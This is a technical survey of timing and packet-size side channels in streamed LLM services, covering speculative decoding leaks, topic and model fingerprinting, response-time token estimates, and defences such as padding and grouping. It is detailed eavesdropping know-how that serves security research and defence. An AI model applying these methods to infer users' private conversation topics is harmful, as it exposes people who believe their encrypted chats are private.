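| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 83% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Average of all 28 models | – | 72% | 92% | 93% |

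Timing alone was clearly better than guessing for most models but much less informative than size. Where a service sent tokens one at a time, the sizes revealed each token's length, and adding timing usually made almost no difference. Timing mattered more where services sent tokens in groups, which obscured the individual lengths. Timing alone outperformed size for only four of the 28 models, including the three Gemini models, which had the largest groups. For Claude 3 Haiku, the two were equally informative, and combining them raised the score by 11 points.

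The scores for timing alone probably reflect more than rhythm. The classifiers received the whole sequence of delays, padded with zeros to a fixed length, so they could also learn from the number of messages in an answer. Answers to 100 versions of the same question are likely to be similar in length. The study does not separate the effect of message count from that of the timing of individual tokens.

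The classifiers also did not have to number any tokens. They classified each answer as a whole and could use its length, its average speed or a characteristic opening. Gemini 1.5 Flash's messages contained about 55 tokens each, so an observer could not have timed the tokens individually, yet the topic score was 84%. A high score therefore shows that the traffic reveals the subject of a conversation, but it is no evidence that an observer could find token 50.

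McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier would detect a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. They caution that this projection extrapolates from a much more balanced test set.

### Identifying the model from its rhythm

Models differ in their typical inter-token delays, so an observer who can identify the model knows roughly what delay to expect. Alhazbi and colleagues ran 16 small models on the same computer. On the GPU, the average delay ranged from 2.9 ms for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 9.9 ms for a Gemma model with nine billion. On the CPU, it ranged from 20 to 140 ms. The models still had distinct timing patterns when the researchers made them repeat the same text, so the differences did not come from what the models wrote.

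They then recorded encrypted traffic from ten commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Because noise makes single delays unreliable, they divided the traffic into overlapping half-second windows and summarised each window with 36 features, such as the average delay, how regular the delays were, and the relation between packet size and timing. They trained a neural network to recognise the models from these features.

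The published version reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The classifier scored 85% on recordings from a different day, 74% on other networks and 71% through a VPN, which sends the traffic through an additional encrypted connection. All three scores are far above chance for a choice among ten models. The 11-point drop between the first two shows that the classifier had partly learned characteristics of the network rather than the model. It also uses packet sizes, so the scores do not isolate the contribution of timing.

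Pouryousef and colleagues reached 97.7% in identifying ten models, but under easier conditions. They ran the models themselves and compared the models' answers to the same prompt. For a given model, the category of the prompt also affected the delays between packets. Mathematical reasoning and code generation, for example, could require different amounts of work. Pouryousef and colleagues note that their measurements cannot separate the time the model spent on a token from the effects of the server and of how the output was divided into packets.

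This limits how well an observer who has recognised the model can use its timing to count tokens. The observer learns a typical delay between packets under certain conditions, and needs to know how many tokens a packet usually holds to convert that delay into the duration of a decode step. These timings can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their classifier on one day and repeated the test over a month. It continued to work on two Claude 3 models, gradually lost accuracy on GPT-4 Turbo and suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

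## When one step produces several tokens

Ordinary generation produces one token per decode step, so an observer can count tokens by counting steps. With speculative decoding, one step can produce several tokens, and the number varies from step to step, which makes positions harder to infer. But the number of tokens per step also depends on the text, which creates a new signal.

### Draft, check, accept, correct

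Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). A large model needs one pass for every token it writes, but it can check several tokens in a single pass. The reason is the same as for prefill: the tokens already exist, so the model can work on all of them at once. A decode step then has four parts:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next *k* tokens.
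2. The large model processes all *k* drafts in one pass and computes how probable it finds each of them.
3. The software goes through the drafts from left to right and accepts them until the first rejection. It discards all later drafts, because they continue a text that no longer exists.
4. The large model supplies a replacement for the rejected token. If it rejected none, the same pass supplies one extra token after the last draft.

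Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the small model drafts "Paris", a comma, "and" and "it". The large model accepts "Paris" and the comma but rejects "and", producing "which" instead. The step produces three tokens and discards the drafted "it".

If the large model gives a drafted token the probability *p* and the small model gave it *q*, the software accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). For example, a token that the small model gave 60% and the large one gives 30% is accepted half the time. If the software rejects the token, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution that favours tokens to which the small model gave too low a probability. With this correction, the finished text follows the same probabilities as ordinary generation, so speculative decoding affects only the timing and grouping of the tokens.

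Each step produces between one and *k* + 1 tokens. In an example from the original paper, the large model needed nine passes for 38 tokens. An observer who counted one token per pass would number the last token 9 instead of 38.

### The expected yield

Let *a* be the probability that the large model accepts a draft, and assume that it is the same for every draft and independent of what happened to the others. A step yields more than *i* tokens only if the first *i* drafts all pass, which has probability *a*^*i*. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of tokens per step:

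1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2 ≈ 3.4 tokens. Both values are realistic. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* allows up to four drafts, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives typical acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models.

Few steps actually produce three or four tokens, however:

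| Tokens produced in the step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 41% |

The standard deviation is 1.6 tokens per step, and over *n* independent steps it grows to 1.6 × √*n*. After 30 steps, the observer would expect the model to be at token 101, give or take 9, and after 100 steps at token 336, give or take 16. A wrong value of *a* causes a larger error. A step yields 2.8 tokens on average for *a* = 0.7 and 4.1 for *a* = 0.9, so 100 steps could produce anywhere from 277 to 410 tokens.

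The independence assumption is only an approximation. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, use a more general form. If *r*ᵢ is the probability that draft *i* passes once all the earlier ones have passed, the expected yield is

1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ₖ

In measurements, these probabilities differ, and not always in the same direction. *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) tested multi-token prediction, in which a small add-on predictor built for the large model supplies the drafts. The large model, Google's Gemma 4, received two drafts per step. On plain text, it accepted the first draft in 74.3% of steps and the second in 62.8%. If acceptance were independent, the second figure would be 0.743², or about 55%. When the first draft was accepted, the second was accepted 85% of the time. Acceptances therefore clustered, which makes the yield more uneven than the simple formula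 implies.

In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a steep decline instead. With multi-token prediction on GLM-4.5-Air, acceptance fell from 92% for the first draft token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. They attribute this to the published version of the model, which includes only the predictor for the first draft token and reuses it for the others.

### The same ten tokens on two timelines

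Suppose a model writes "Once upon a time there lived seven dentists in a", where each word is one token. An ordinary step takes 10 ms, and a speculative step with four drafts takes 12 ms because drafting and checking add work. The numbers in the two lower rows are token positions.

```
Time (ms)     0    10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90   100
Ordinary           1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10
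Speculative         1-5   6     7     8     9-10
```

The small model drafts "Once upon a time" correctly, and the large model adds "there". The next three words are surprising, so each takes its own step. In the last step, the large model accepts "in" but replaces the next drafted word, "the", with "a". The text is complete after 60 ms instead of 100 ms.

When five steps produce ten tokens, an observer who sees only the steps counts five. In ordinary decoding, a double gap can reveal a missed token, but here the steps are still evenly spaced, so there are no double gaps to find.

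Counting embedding lookups, by contrast, overestimates the number of tokens, because the lookups include drafts that the large model later rejects. Five steps that each look up four draft tokens and one earlier token make 25 lookups for ten tokens of text. An observer on the network can still number the tokens correctly if each one travels in its own packet, since the first burst then contains five packets, one for each token. If the service puts all the tokens of a step into one packet, the observer has to estimate their number from the packet's size.

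The interval between steps and the average yield, or number of tokens per step, together predict the speed of an answer quite well. In Sah's measurements, the typical interval was 10.4 ms in ordinary decoding and 12.1 to 12.4 ms with two drafts. A speculative step produced an average of 2.37 tokens for plain text, 2.58 for reasoning tasks and 2.60 for calls to external tools. Dividing yield by interval gives 196, 207 and 209 tokens a second, close to the measured speeds of 193, 205 and 205. An observer who knows the average speed and the step interval can therefore estimate the average yield, but not how many tokens each step produced. The yield was 8% lower for plain text than for reasoning, so an observer who used the wrong yield would misplace token 250 by about 20 positions.

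### Yields that change within an answer

Even a correct average for tokens per step may not hold throughout an answer. Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026) found in *Test-Time Speculation* that steps yield fewer tokens as answers get longer. On one set of mathematics problems, the average was 3.7 tokens per step over the first 10,000 tokens and 1.5 over the last 10,000. An observer who kept using the early figure would count 2,200 tokens too many in every 1,000 late steps. Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline to draft models typically being trained on texts of no more than about 2,000 tokens.

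Liu and colleagues observed the opposite trend. In the longest answers to a set of science questions, the yield rose from about 2.5 to 5.7 tokens. Both teams used the model Qwen3-8B and the drafting method EAGLE-3, which predicts tokens from the large model's internal states. But the questions differed, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to 20 drafts per step in this measurement to find the longest run that the large model would accept. Because the results disagree, an observer has no general correction for late tokens and would have to derive one from recordings of the same model, drafting method and kind of task.

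Text that the model reads can also change how many tokens each step produces. Jones and colleagues showed that a passage planted in a document could make the two models disagree more often. In the strongest case, a summary took 3.2 times as many passes of the large model per token as it did without the passage.

### What bursts and pauses reveal

An observer who can see how many tokens each step produced can tell where the easy and hard passages of the answer are without learning any of its words. In the timeline, a burst of five tokens marks the stock opening of a fairy tale, and the slow stretch after it marks the unusual part.

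"Easy" here means easy for the draft model to predict, not necessarily simple or certain. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) compared code, mathematics, logic and open-ended chat, using 200 prompts. Chat had the highest acceptance rate, even though the model was most uncertain about the next token there. Across all four kinds of task, the correlation between uncertainty and acceptance was weak, between −0.20 and −0.15. A slow passage is therefore poor evidence that a question was difficult for the model.

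What an observer can infer from a burst also depends on the source of the drafts. In *n*-gram drafting, phrases are copied from the prompt or the answer so far, without a draft model. Liu and colleagues found that this method usually produced short runs, but occasionally more than 15 tokens in one step. In code editing, these bursts typically came from repeated names, function templates or class definitions. With this method, a long burst suggests that the answer is repeating earlier text. The average number of tokens per step also dropped near the end of long reasoning tasks, probably because the model was moving from repetitive working to the final answer. That drop could help an observer locate the final answer, but it is an average over many requests and may not be visible in a single one.

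### Carlini and Nasr's experiments

Carlini and Nasr were the first to turn these speed differences into an attack. They measured the services as they were in 2023 and 2024.

Carlini and Nasr tested whether OpenAI's models produced predictable text faster. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The GPT-4 of June 2023 was equally fast on both. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests 10% faster than hard ones, and the April 2024 release answered them twice as fast. They could not see which technique OpenAI had introduced, and speculative decoding is only one of several that would have this effect. Their classifier became more successful with each release, which supports the view that it relied on the new optimisations.

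Carlini and Nasr also compared the timing of 100 answers to each of the two requests described above, one for 50 ordered numbers and one for 50 random ones. The two rhythms were similar at first. Near the 50th token, the answers with ordered numbers paused and then delivered two tokens very quickly, while the answers with random numbers continued as before. They interpret this as a switch from one way of generating text to another. Commas or line breaks normally take up tokens too, so the 50th token probably came well before the 50th number, and the pause does not mark the end of the list.

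The researchers tested five public techniques for faster generation on systems they ran themselves. A simulated user held a multi-round conversation about either medical symptoms or a programming task while an observer recorded the encrypted traffic. After ten messages, the classifier identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the techniques ran on different models, these results do not show which technique leaks most.

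The results on ChatGPT's website were weaker. From a single answer, the classifier distinguished the two topics with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified which of ten languages an answer was in about half the time. In these tests, the classifier used packet sizes as well as timing, but only for the first 400 packets, so that it could not rely on an answer's total length.

Some timing profiles went out of date within a month, as described above. Carlini and Nasr suggest that the gradual decline on GPT-4 Turbo came from frequent server changes or shifts in how people used the model. A profile depends on the draft model and the server as much as on the text, so a provider that replaces either may unintentionally make old profiles useless.

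Carlini and Nasr also showed, on open systems, that an attacker who can add text to a user's requests and time the answers can recover secret numbers from the prompt.

### The number of tokens per step as a fingerprint

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used the yield of each step directly. For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the yield of one step carries about 2.1 bits of information, and picking one prompt out of 50 takes 5.6 bits, so three steps would be enough if the yields were independent and repeated exactly in every run. In practice the yields vary between runs, but an answer has many steps.

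Wei and colleagues imagined a medical chatbot that answers a known set of questions. They chose 50 questions about illnesses, recorded up to 30 answers to each and trained a classifier on the sequence of packet sizes, with one value per step. They then tested it on five new answers per question. Guessing the question at random would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens.

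| Drafting method | Source of the drafts | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A stored collection of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | A predictor attached to the large model | 77.6% | 24.0% |

At a higher temperature, the model answers the same question in more varied words, which changes the pattern of accepted drafts. The pattern hardly changed for REST, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the fixed collection from which it takes its drafts.

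The method is much less accurate when the observer knows the subject of a question but not its exact wording. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on rephrased ones, accuracy peaked at 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE.

In the test with EAGLE, the server was more than 1,500 miles (about 2,400 km) from the user. The classifier reached 77.6% with packet sizes but only 14.4% with the delays between packets, and 6.4% with delays when Wei and colleagues simulated a heavily loaded server. Network delays add noise to the timing but don't change the packet sizes. The observer still used timing to group packets, treating those that arrived within 55 ms of each other as one step.

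### Why equal-length tokens do not hide the yield

Padding every token to the same length stops an observer from guessing words from their lengths, but it doesn't hide how many tokens a step produced. If each token takes up 32 bytes, steps with one, three and five tokens produce 32, 96 and 160 bytes, plus a fixed overhead. Padding makes the tokens easier to count, because the observer can subtract the overhead and divide by 32. Without padding, a packet with two long tokens can be as large as one with four short ones.

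Wei and colleagues tested this case. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was still about 80% for BiLD and 40–50% for LADE. Both figures are lower than without padding, so the original packet sizes had also revealed something about word lengths. The remaining accuracy comes from the token counts alone. To hide the counts too, a service would have to pad every step's packet to the size of one with the maximum number of tokens, or stop sending one packet per step.

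The largest number of tokens produced in one step can also reveal a decoder's settings. When text is very repetitive, nearly every draft is accepted, so the number of tokens per step soon reaches its maximum. Wei and colleagues used such text to infer the LADE setting that limits how many tokens it can produce per step. An observer who learns *k* this way still needs the acceptance rate to convert steps into token positions.

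### Current serving software

Speculative decoding is now a standard option in the programs that run language models on servers. A guide from vLLM (2026) compares five ways of drafting, two of which are forms of multi-token prediction. SGLang's *speculative decoding* recommends EAGLE-3 for that program, which also has an adaptive mode for cases where acceptance changes over time.

An outside observer can't assume that a server uses any of them. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* lists no default method or number of drafts, so the operator has to choose. The developers recommend the technique mainly for servers with low to medium traffic. Checking drafts takes computing capacity that a busy server needs for other users. Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE made a Llama model 1.73 times as fast with one request at a time, but only 1.21 times as fast with 128 together. The same average speed can therefore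 correspond to different yields at different times of day.

Diffusion language models depart further from producing one token per step. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied two of them, LLaDA and Dream. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, not necessarily adjacent ones, so it might produce the ninth word before the second. An observer who could time every token perfectly would learn the order in which the model filled the blanks, not the order of the text. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, counting them doesn't reveal the length of the answer either. No one seems to have published a timing attack on such a model yet.

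When a diffusion model only drafts tokens, as in *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026), an ordinary large model checks the drafts from left to right, so tokens are again accepted in the usual order. The expected number of tokens per step follows the same formula as before.

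## Estimating the number of tokens from total response time

A translation service or a program that sorts customer messages may wait until its answer is complete before sending it. An observer on the network then sees a request, a pause and a response, and has to estimate the number of tokens from the total response time.

### The estimate

Adding the network delay *R* in both directions to the earlier formula for token times gives the total time *T* for an answer of *n* tokens. The time to first token *F* now covers only the time on the server, and *d* is again the time per output token:

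*T* = *R* + *F* + (*n* − 1)*d*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1 + (*T* − *R* − *F*) / *d*

Suppose an answer arrives after 3,500 ms, of which the network takes 80 ms and the first token 420 ms. That leaves 3,000 ms of decoding, which at 30 ms per token is enough for 100 more tokens, or 101 in total.

The estimate gives the position of the last token but not the positions of the intermediate ones. A pause after token 10 has the same effect on the total response time as a pause after token 90, so an observer can't tell from the total whether token 51 appeared halfway through decoding.

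The observer can measure *T* directly and estimate *R* by timing a short test message to the server. The observer usually has to infer *F* and *d* from other requests to the same service.

### How errors affect the count

An error in *d* changes the estimate in proportion to the length of the answer. If the true time per token is between 20 and 40 ms, three seconds of decoding could produce 75 to 150 tokens. An error in *F* or *R* shifts the estimate by the same number of tokens however long the answer is. The table shows the error in the estimate when the true time per token is 30 ms. The last row uses the 8% variation per step assumed earlier.

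| Source of error | 20-token answer | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token or network takes 300 ms longer than assumed | 10 tokens | 10 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Estimated time per token 10% too low | 2 tokens | 11 tokens | 111 tokens |
| Random variation of single steps | 0.3 tokens | 0.8 tokens | 2.5 tokens |

The estimate depends most on the time to first token for short answers and on the average speed for long ones. Random variation in step times has little effect because slow and fast steps largely cancel out.

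Epoch AI measured the time to first token of four 2026 models with reasoning switched off. For prompts of around 100,000 tokens, another 10,000 prompt tokens added between 0.07 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.22 seconds for Claude Opus 5. At 30 ms per token, an observer who ignored this delay would count two to seven output tokens too many. The size of the encrypted request roughly indicates the prompt's length, so the observer can partly correct for this delay.

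Waiting times are harder to correct for. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5's time to first token typically deviated from its median by 0.14 seconds (about 5 output tokens) when the requests shared a stored beginning, and by 0.32 seconds (about 11 output tokens) in earlier runs without one. Epoch AI suspects that much of the noise comes from queueing and from how the provider distributes requests among its machines.

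On an overloaded server, the wait for the first token can exceed the decoding time of most answers. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) reports a median time to first token of 63 seconds for a saturated vLLM server, and one request in twenty waited more than twice as long. An observer can then infer almost nothing about the length of a short answer from the total time.

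### Zhang and colleagues' experiments

Zhang and colleagues based an attack on this estimate in December 2024. They first measured the correlation between generation time and the number of tokens. On their own computer, it was at least 0.987 for each of four models, so the token count explained at least 97% of the variation in time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, it was only 0.370, so the token count explained about 14%. They suggested that network congestion, other users' requests and techniques such as speculative decoding weakened the relationship.

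They first tried to infer the target language of a translation. The observer knows the source language, here English, and sees the lengths of the encrypted input and output. Output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte both help identify the target language. To learn typical values of these ratios, the observer has the service translate 1,000 sentences into each language. The observer then collects 50 of the user's requests with the same target language and finds the language whose typical values match best.

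The attack doesn't need the exact token count. The observer can divide the output length by the decoding time instead, which changes the first ratio by a constant factor. This factor is the same in the observer's own recordings if the server runs at the same speed.

Zhang and colleagues placed the user's computer in Ohio and the server in Oregon and subtracted the network delay. The average precision was 83.2% for the model Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50, all within 1.5 percentage points of the results with exact token counts. The observer always recognised Chinese and Russian, but precision for Spanish with Tower was only 52%, because related languages have similar ratios.

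These figures depend on having many requests and on information other than timing. With exact counts, Tower's average was 48% for one request and 82.5% for 50. Using only the ratio of output to input bytes, which requires no timing, gave about 70%.

The second target was the result of a binary classification. The model had to name a category and explain its choice, and explanations for one category tended to be longer. For example, when Gemma 2 compared two arguments, it usually wrote more if it judged them to be different. The observer runs the task on known inputs to find the length that best separates the two categories.

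With exact counts and balanced examples in the prompt, this worked in 63–67% of cases on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Success rose by an average of 15% when the examples gave longer explanations for the category that already tended to get them. With three such examples per category, the success rate on the same model was 75.8% using timing, 3.5 points lower than with exact counts. Using timing against GPT-4o over the internet, it was 74.7%.

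This last result is possible despite the correlation of only 0.370 because the observer only needs to know whether an answer is longer or shorter than the threshold. An estimate can be off by many tokens and still give the right category. The researchers had also measured the correlation without correcting for changes in the service's speed.

More recent work supports the link between subject and length. Pouryousef and colleagues note that a prompt's category affects how much a model generates and for how long. Their classifier inferred the category from six options with an average accuracy of 76.7%, but it also used packet sizes and the timing of streamed answers, so the result does not show how accurate total time alone would be.

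### Measuring server load with test requests

To correct for GPT-4o's changing speed, Zhang and colleagues sent the service a test request every minute during the attack. Streaming the answers let them measure the current time to first token and time per output token. They took the median of five measurements so that one slow answer would not distort the estimate, then used the results to convert the user's response time into a token count.

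They compared this method with two simpler ones, one using the uncorrected response time and the other a fixed average speed. Over five days, the method using test requests gave the best average result. Its advantage was about 6% on the fifth day and small when conditions were stable.

The correction accounted more for changes in server speed than for changes in network delay. Apart from outliers, the network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per output token varied by more than a factor of two. The network delay is also added only once, whereas a change in the time per token affects every decode step. If the network delay is 50 ms, a 30% increase adds 15 ms, which is the time for half a token at 30 ms per token. If the time per token rises from 20 to 40 ms, an answer with 100 decode steps takes two seconds longer.

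Test requests work only if they run under the same conditions as the user's request. A large provider may send the two to different machines, and then the test measures the queue and speed of the wrong machine.

### Request batching and other users' prompts

In their tests on open models, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the server handled one request at a time. Commercial services rarely do this, because it wastes capacity. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, a graphics processor that serves a single user has to read the whole model from memory for every token. With request batching, the server reads the model once to compute a token for each of many users. Zhang and colleagues expect total time to remain roughly proportional to the token count under batching, since each step still produces one token per request. That may be right when the load is constant, but the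 duration of a step depends on how many requests share it.

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured this effect while studying whether models can answer quickly enough to control laboratory equipment. They ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics card with vLLM and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once. Some answers included long reasoning, and others had only seven tokens.

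| Average | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, long answers | 1.95 s | 9.33 s |
| Time per output token | 28 ms | 56 ms |
| Decoding time, long answers | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Length of long answers | 1,359 tokens | 1,430 tokens |
| Decoding time, seven-token answers | 0.91 s | 5.04 s |

If an observer measured the server with 8 requests and then used those values with 56 requests, they would estimate about 3,000 tokens for the average long answer, more than twice the true number.

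Other users' prompts also slowed the short answers. At 56 ms per token, the six tokens after the first should have taken about a third of a second, but they took 5 seconds because the prefills for those prompts delayed the decode steps of answers already in progress. Even an observer who knew the correct average time per token would estimate about 90 tokens instead of seven. In a long answer, the same delay would be a much smaller share of the total response time.

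Sending all the requests at once made the delays longer than normal. In a separate test, Barazandeh and colleagues simulated up to 56 laboratories whose requests arrived in the course of ordinary work. There was almost no queueing, but the time per token still rose from 27–30 ms with 8 laboratories to 42–70 ms with 56. Server load can therefore make an estimated token count wrong by a factor of two even when no request waits long.

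Test requests can correct for the average effect of batching if they run on the same machine at the same time, because all the requests in a batch share its steps. They correct less well for delays caused by other users' prompts, since a prompt that delays the user's answer may arrive just before or after the test request runs.

Commercial services differ widely in how stable their response times are. For *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question to several services every hour for five days, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The standard deviation of the response time was 4% of the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama 3.1 70B hosted by Together AI. For a 512-token answer, an estimate based on the average speed would typically be off by about 19 tokens for Gemini and 188 for GPT-4o. The largest Llama model took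 6.5 seconds in one case and 450 seconds in another.

Paying for faster service can make the timing more informative. In a later test, OpenAI's priority tier reduced GPT-4o's variation from 26% to 16% and almost halved its average response time.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and services often hide it from the user. These hidden tokens take time like any others. If the answer arrives all at once, the formula therefore estimates the hidden and visible tokens together. If the service streams the answer, the hidden tokens fall into the pause *P* before the first visible token, and their number *h* should be

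*h* = (*P* − *R* − *F*) / *d*

Here *F* is the time to the first hidden token. In *Exstill*'s example of the delay, 2,000 reasoning tokens take 3.8 seconds with one model and 5.6 seconds with another, based on their measured speeds on a current graphics processor.

The timing model implies that the length of the pause depends on the number of hidden tokens, but no published experiment seems to have tested how accurately the number can be estimated from the pause. Some studies give indirect evidence by reporting both reasoning token counts and response times.

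Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject laboratory samples, and let the model choose how much to reason. Of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds, 96.1% involved no reasoning tokens. Slower answers had a median of 225 reasoning tokens, and no answer with more than 400 arrived within 2.1 seconds. The visible answers were very short, so nearly all of the difference in response time arose before they began. Response time could therefore indicate fairly well whether the model had reasoned, but these results do not show that it can give a precise token count.

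*TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of finding quotations in transcripts, gives less clear results. On a harder version of the task, GPT-5's median number of reasoning tokens rose from 640 to 800, and its average response time rose from 22.6 to 25.5 seconds. This would fit the timing model if each reasoning token took 18 ms and everything else took about 11 seconds. For the smaller GPT-5 nano, however, reasoning tokens rose by 18% and response time by less than 2%. Comparing medians with averages may explain part of the mismatch, but a fixed time per token clearly does not fit both models' figures.

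A pause can also have other causes. Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang, in *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning*, found that web searches took up an average of 73% of GPT-5's total time on research tasks. An observer who attributed all of this time to reasoning would greatly overestimate the number of tokens. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that web searches produce a recognisable traffic pattern, so an observer might be able to subtract the time they take. It also reports, though, that encrypted traffic patterns alone do not show where reasoning ends and the answer begins.

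Without that boundary, the total time is a poor guide to the length of the visible answer. In *The Single-File Test* (2026), which had several models write web pages, reasoning took an average of 40% of the response time, and 73% for the Grok models. If hidden and visible tokens took equally long, an observer who ignored reasoning would estimate a typical Grok answer to be almost four times its actual length.

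A reliable estimate would also interest customers, who pay for hidden tokens but cannot count them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes predicting the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can manipulate this method and two others. Timing would give customers another way to check their bills, but a provider could defeat this check too by delaying answers to match an inflated count.

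## Hiding token timing by grouping and regular release

A service that streams its answers can protect its users from a network observer through its choice of how many tokens to put in each packet, how large to make the packet and when to send it. If the service sends each token in its own packet as soon as the model produces it, the observer can count the tokens, work out each one's position and see how long it took. The table shows how much of this information each defence hides.

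| Defence | Individual delays | Token positions | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding packets to hide their sizes | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Random delay of each packet | Blurred | Visible | Visible |
| Fixed groups of tokens | Only the sum for each group | Known to within one group | Known to within one group |
| Groups closed by a timer, with padded sizes | Hidden | Estimated from the average speed | Estimated from the duration |
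| Constant-rate release | Hidden | Exact if every message carries one token, otherwise estimated | Exact or estimated in the same way |
| Constant-rate release with a padded ending | Hidden | As above, up to the padding | Hidden |
| Delaying the whole stream equally | Visible after the first token | Visible | Visible |

### Token grouping

If every packet holds exactly *g* tokens, packet *k* carries tokens (*k* − 1)*g* + 1 to *kg*. With groups of five, the tenth packet carries tokens 46 to 50. The observer therefore knows each position to within five tokens, however long the answer is. A stream of 20 packets contains 96 to 100 tokens, and the size of the last packet may narrow the range further.

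Grouping hides more of the timing. A packet leaves when its last token is ready, so with *g* tokens per packet, the gap between two packets is the sum of *g* inter-token delays. At 20 ms per token, a group of five takes 100 ms. If one token takes 20 ms longer than usual, the gap is 120 ms regardless of which token was slow. Grouping also delays the text slightly, holding the first token of each group for 80 ms and the average token for 40 ms.

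A service can also group tokens by time, for example by sending whatever is ready every 100 ms. The number of tokens in a group then depends on the model's speed, and the packet size can reveal that number. *NetEcho* (October 2025) reports that DeepSeek's API sent about 264 bytes of labels with each token, so an 804-byte packet held three tokens with 12 characters in total.

To hide the number of tokens in each packet, the service has to pad all packets to the same size. The observer can then only estimate token positions from the average speed, with an error that grows as the answer continues.

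When tokens are sent in groups of constant size, an observer can track positions precisely but learn little about the text. In *NetEcho*'s measurements, 98% of the packets from GPT-4o's API held two tokens. At that rate, a 500-token answer would arrive in about 250 packets, about five of them irregular. If each irregular packet held one token more or fewer than usual, an observer who assumed two tokens per packet would be off by at most about five tokens at the end. A classifier given only the group sizes identified the topic of a conversation in 10–11% of cases, which is about chance with ten topics.

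### Groups of five in simulation and in practice

McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering and simulated grouping on traffic they had already recorded. They merged packets that had arrived simultaneously, then joined every *N* consecutive packets into one by adding up their sizes and the gaps between them. For most of the models they tested, groups of five or more removed most of the risk. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, however, groups of five lowered the classifiers' score only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the researchers could not explain why.

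Several real services with groups near or above that size remained exposed. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, if one conversation in 10,000 were relevant, an observer could still find 5% of the relevant conversations without false alarms on Alibaba's two Qwen models (an estimated 4.4 tokens per message), Claude 3 Haiku (6.0) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (17.7).

Exposure varied by model. On the Qwen models, the observer could find 20% of the conversations about money laundering without false alarms. If the observer tried to find even 10% of them on the other models, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations for Claude and 4.0% for Gemini would be about money laundering. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with about 55 tokens per message, was even better protected. If the observer tried to find just 5%, only 0.4% of the flagged conversations would be on that topic.

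The gap between simulation and practice may arise because the simulated groups all had the same number of packets, whereas a real service's groups may vary in size with the text. The services also ran different models from those in the simulation. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers grouped tokens to reduce the number of network messages or screen updates, not to protect privacy. They recommend testing each service separately, because an average group size of five does not guarantee much protection.

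### What providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some of the others declined to act, and some had not replied by November.

According to Microsoft, OpenAI added random text of varying length to its streamed messages, in a field named "obfuscation". Microsoft's cloud service Azure later adopted the same method, and Mistral added a field named "p" with a similar effect. This padding hides token lengths but does not change the timing or order of the messages.

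In a test on Azure's GPT-4o-mini, padding lowered the topic score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or attribute the remaining success to timing and to the accumulated sizes of many messages, in which random lengths partly average out. They consider the practical risk low with current methods, but their main experiment gives some reason for caution. In that experiment, the topic score for the same model on Azure was 93.4% without padding, and at that score an observer was still projected to find 5% of the relevant conversations without false alarms. The two experiments used different recordings, so the comparison is rough.

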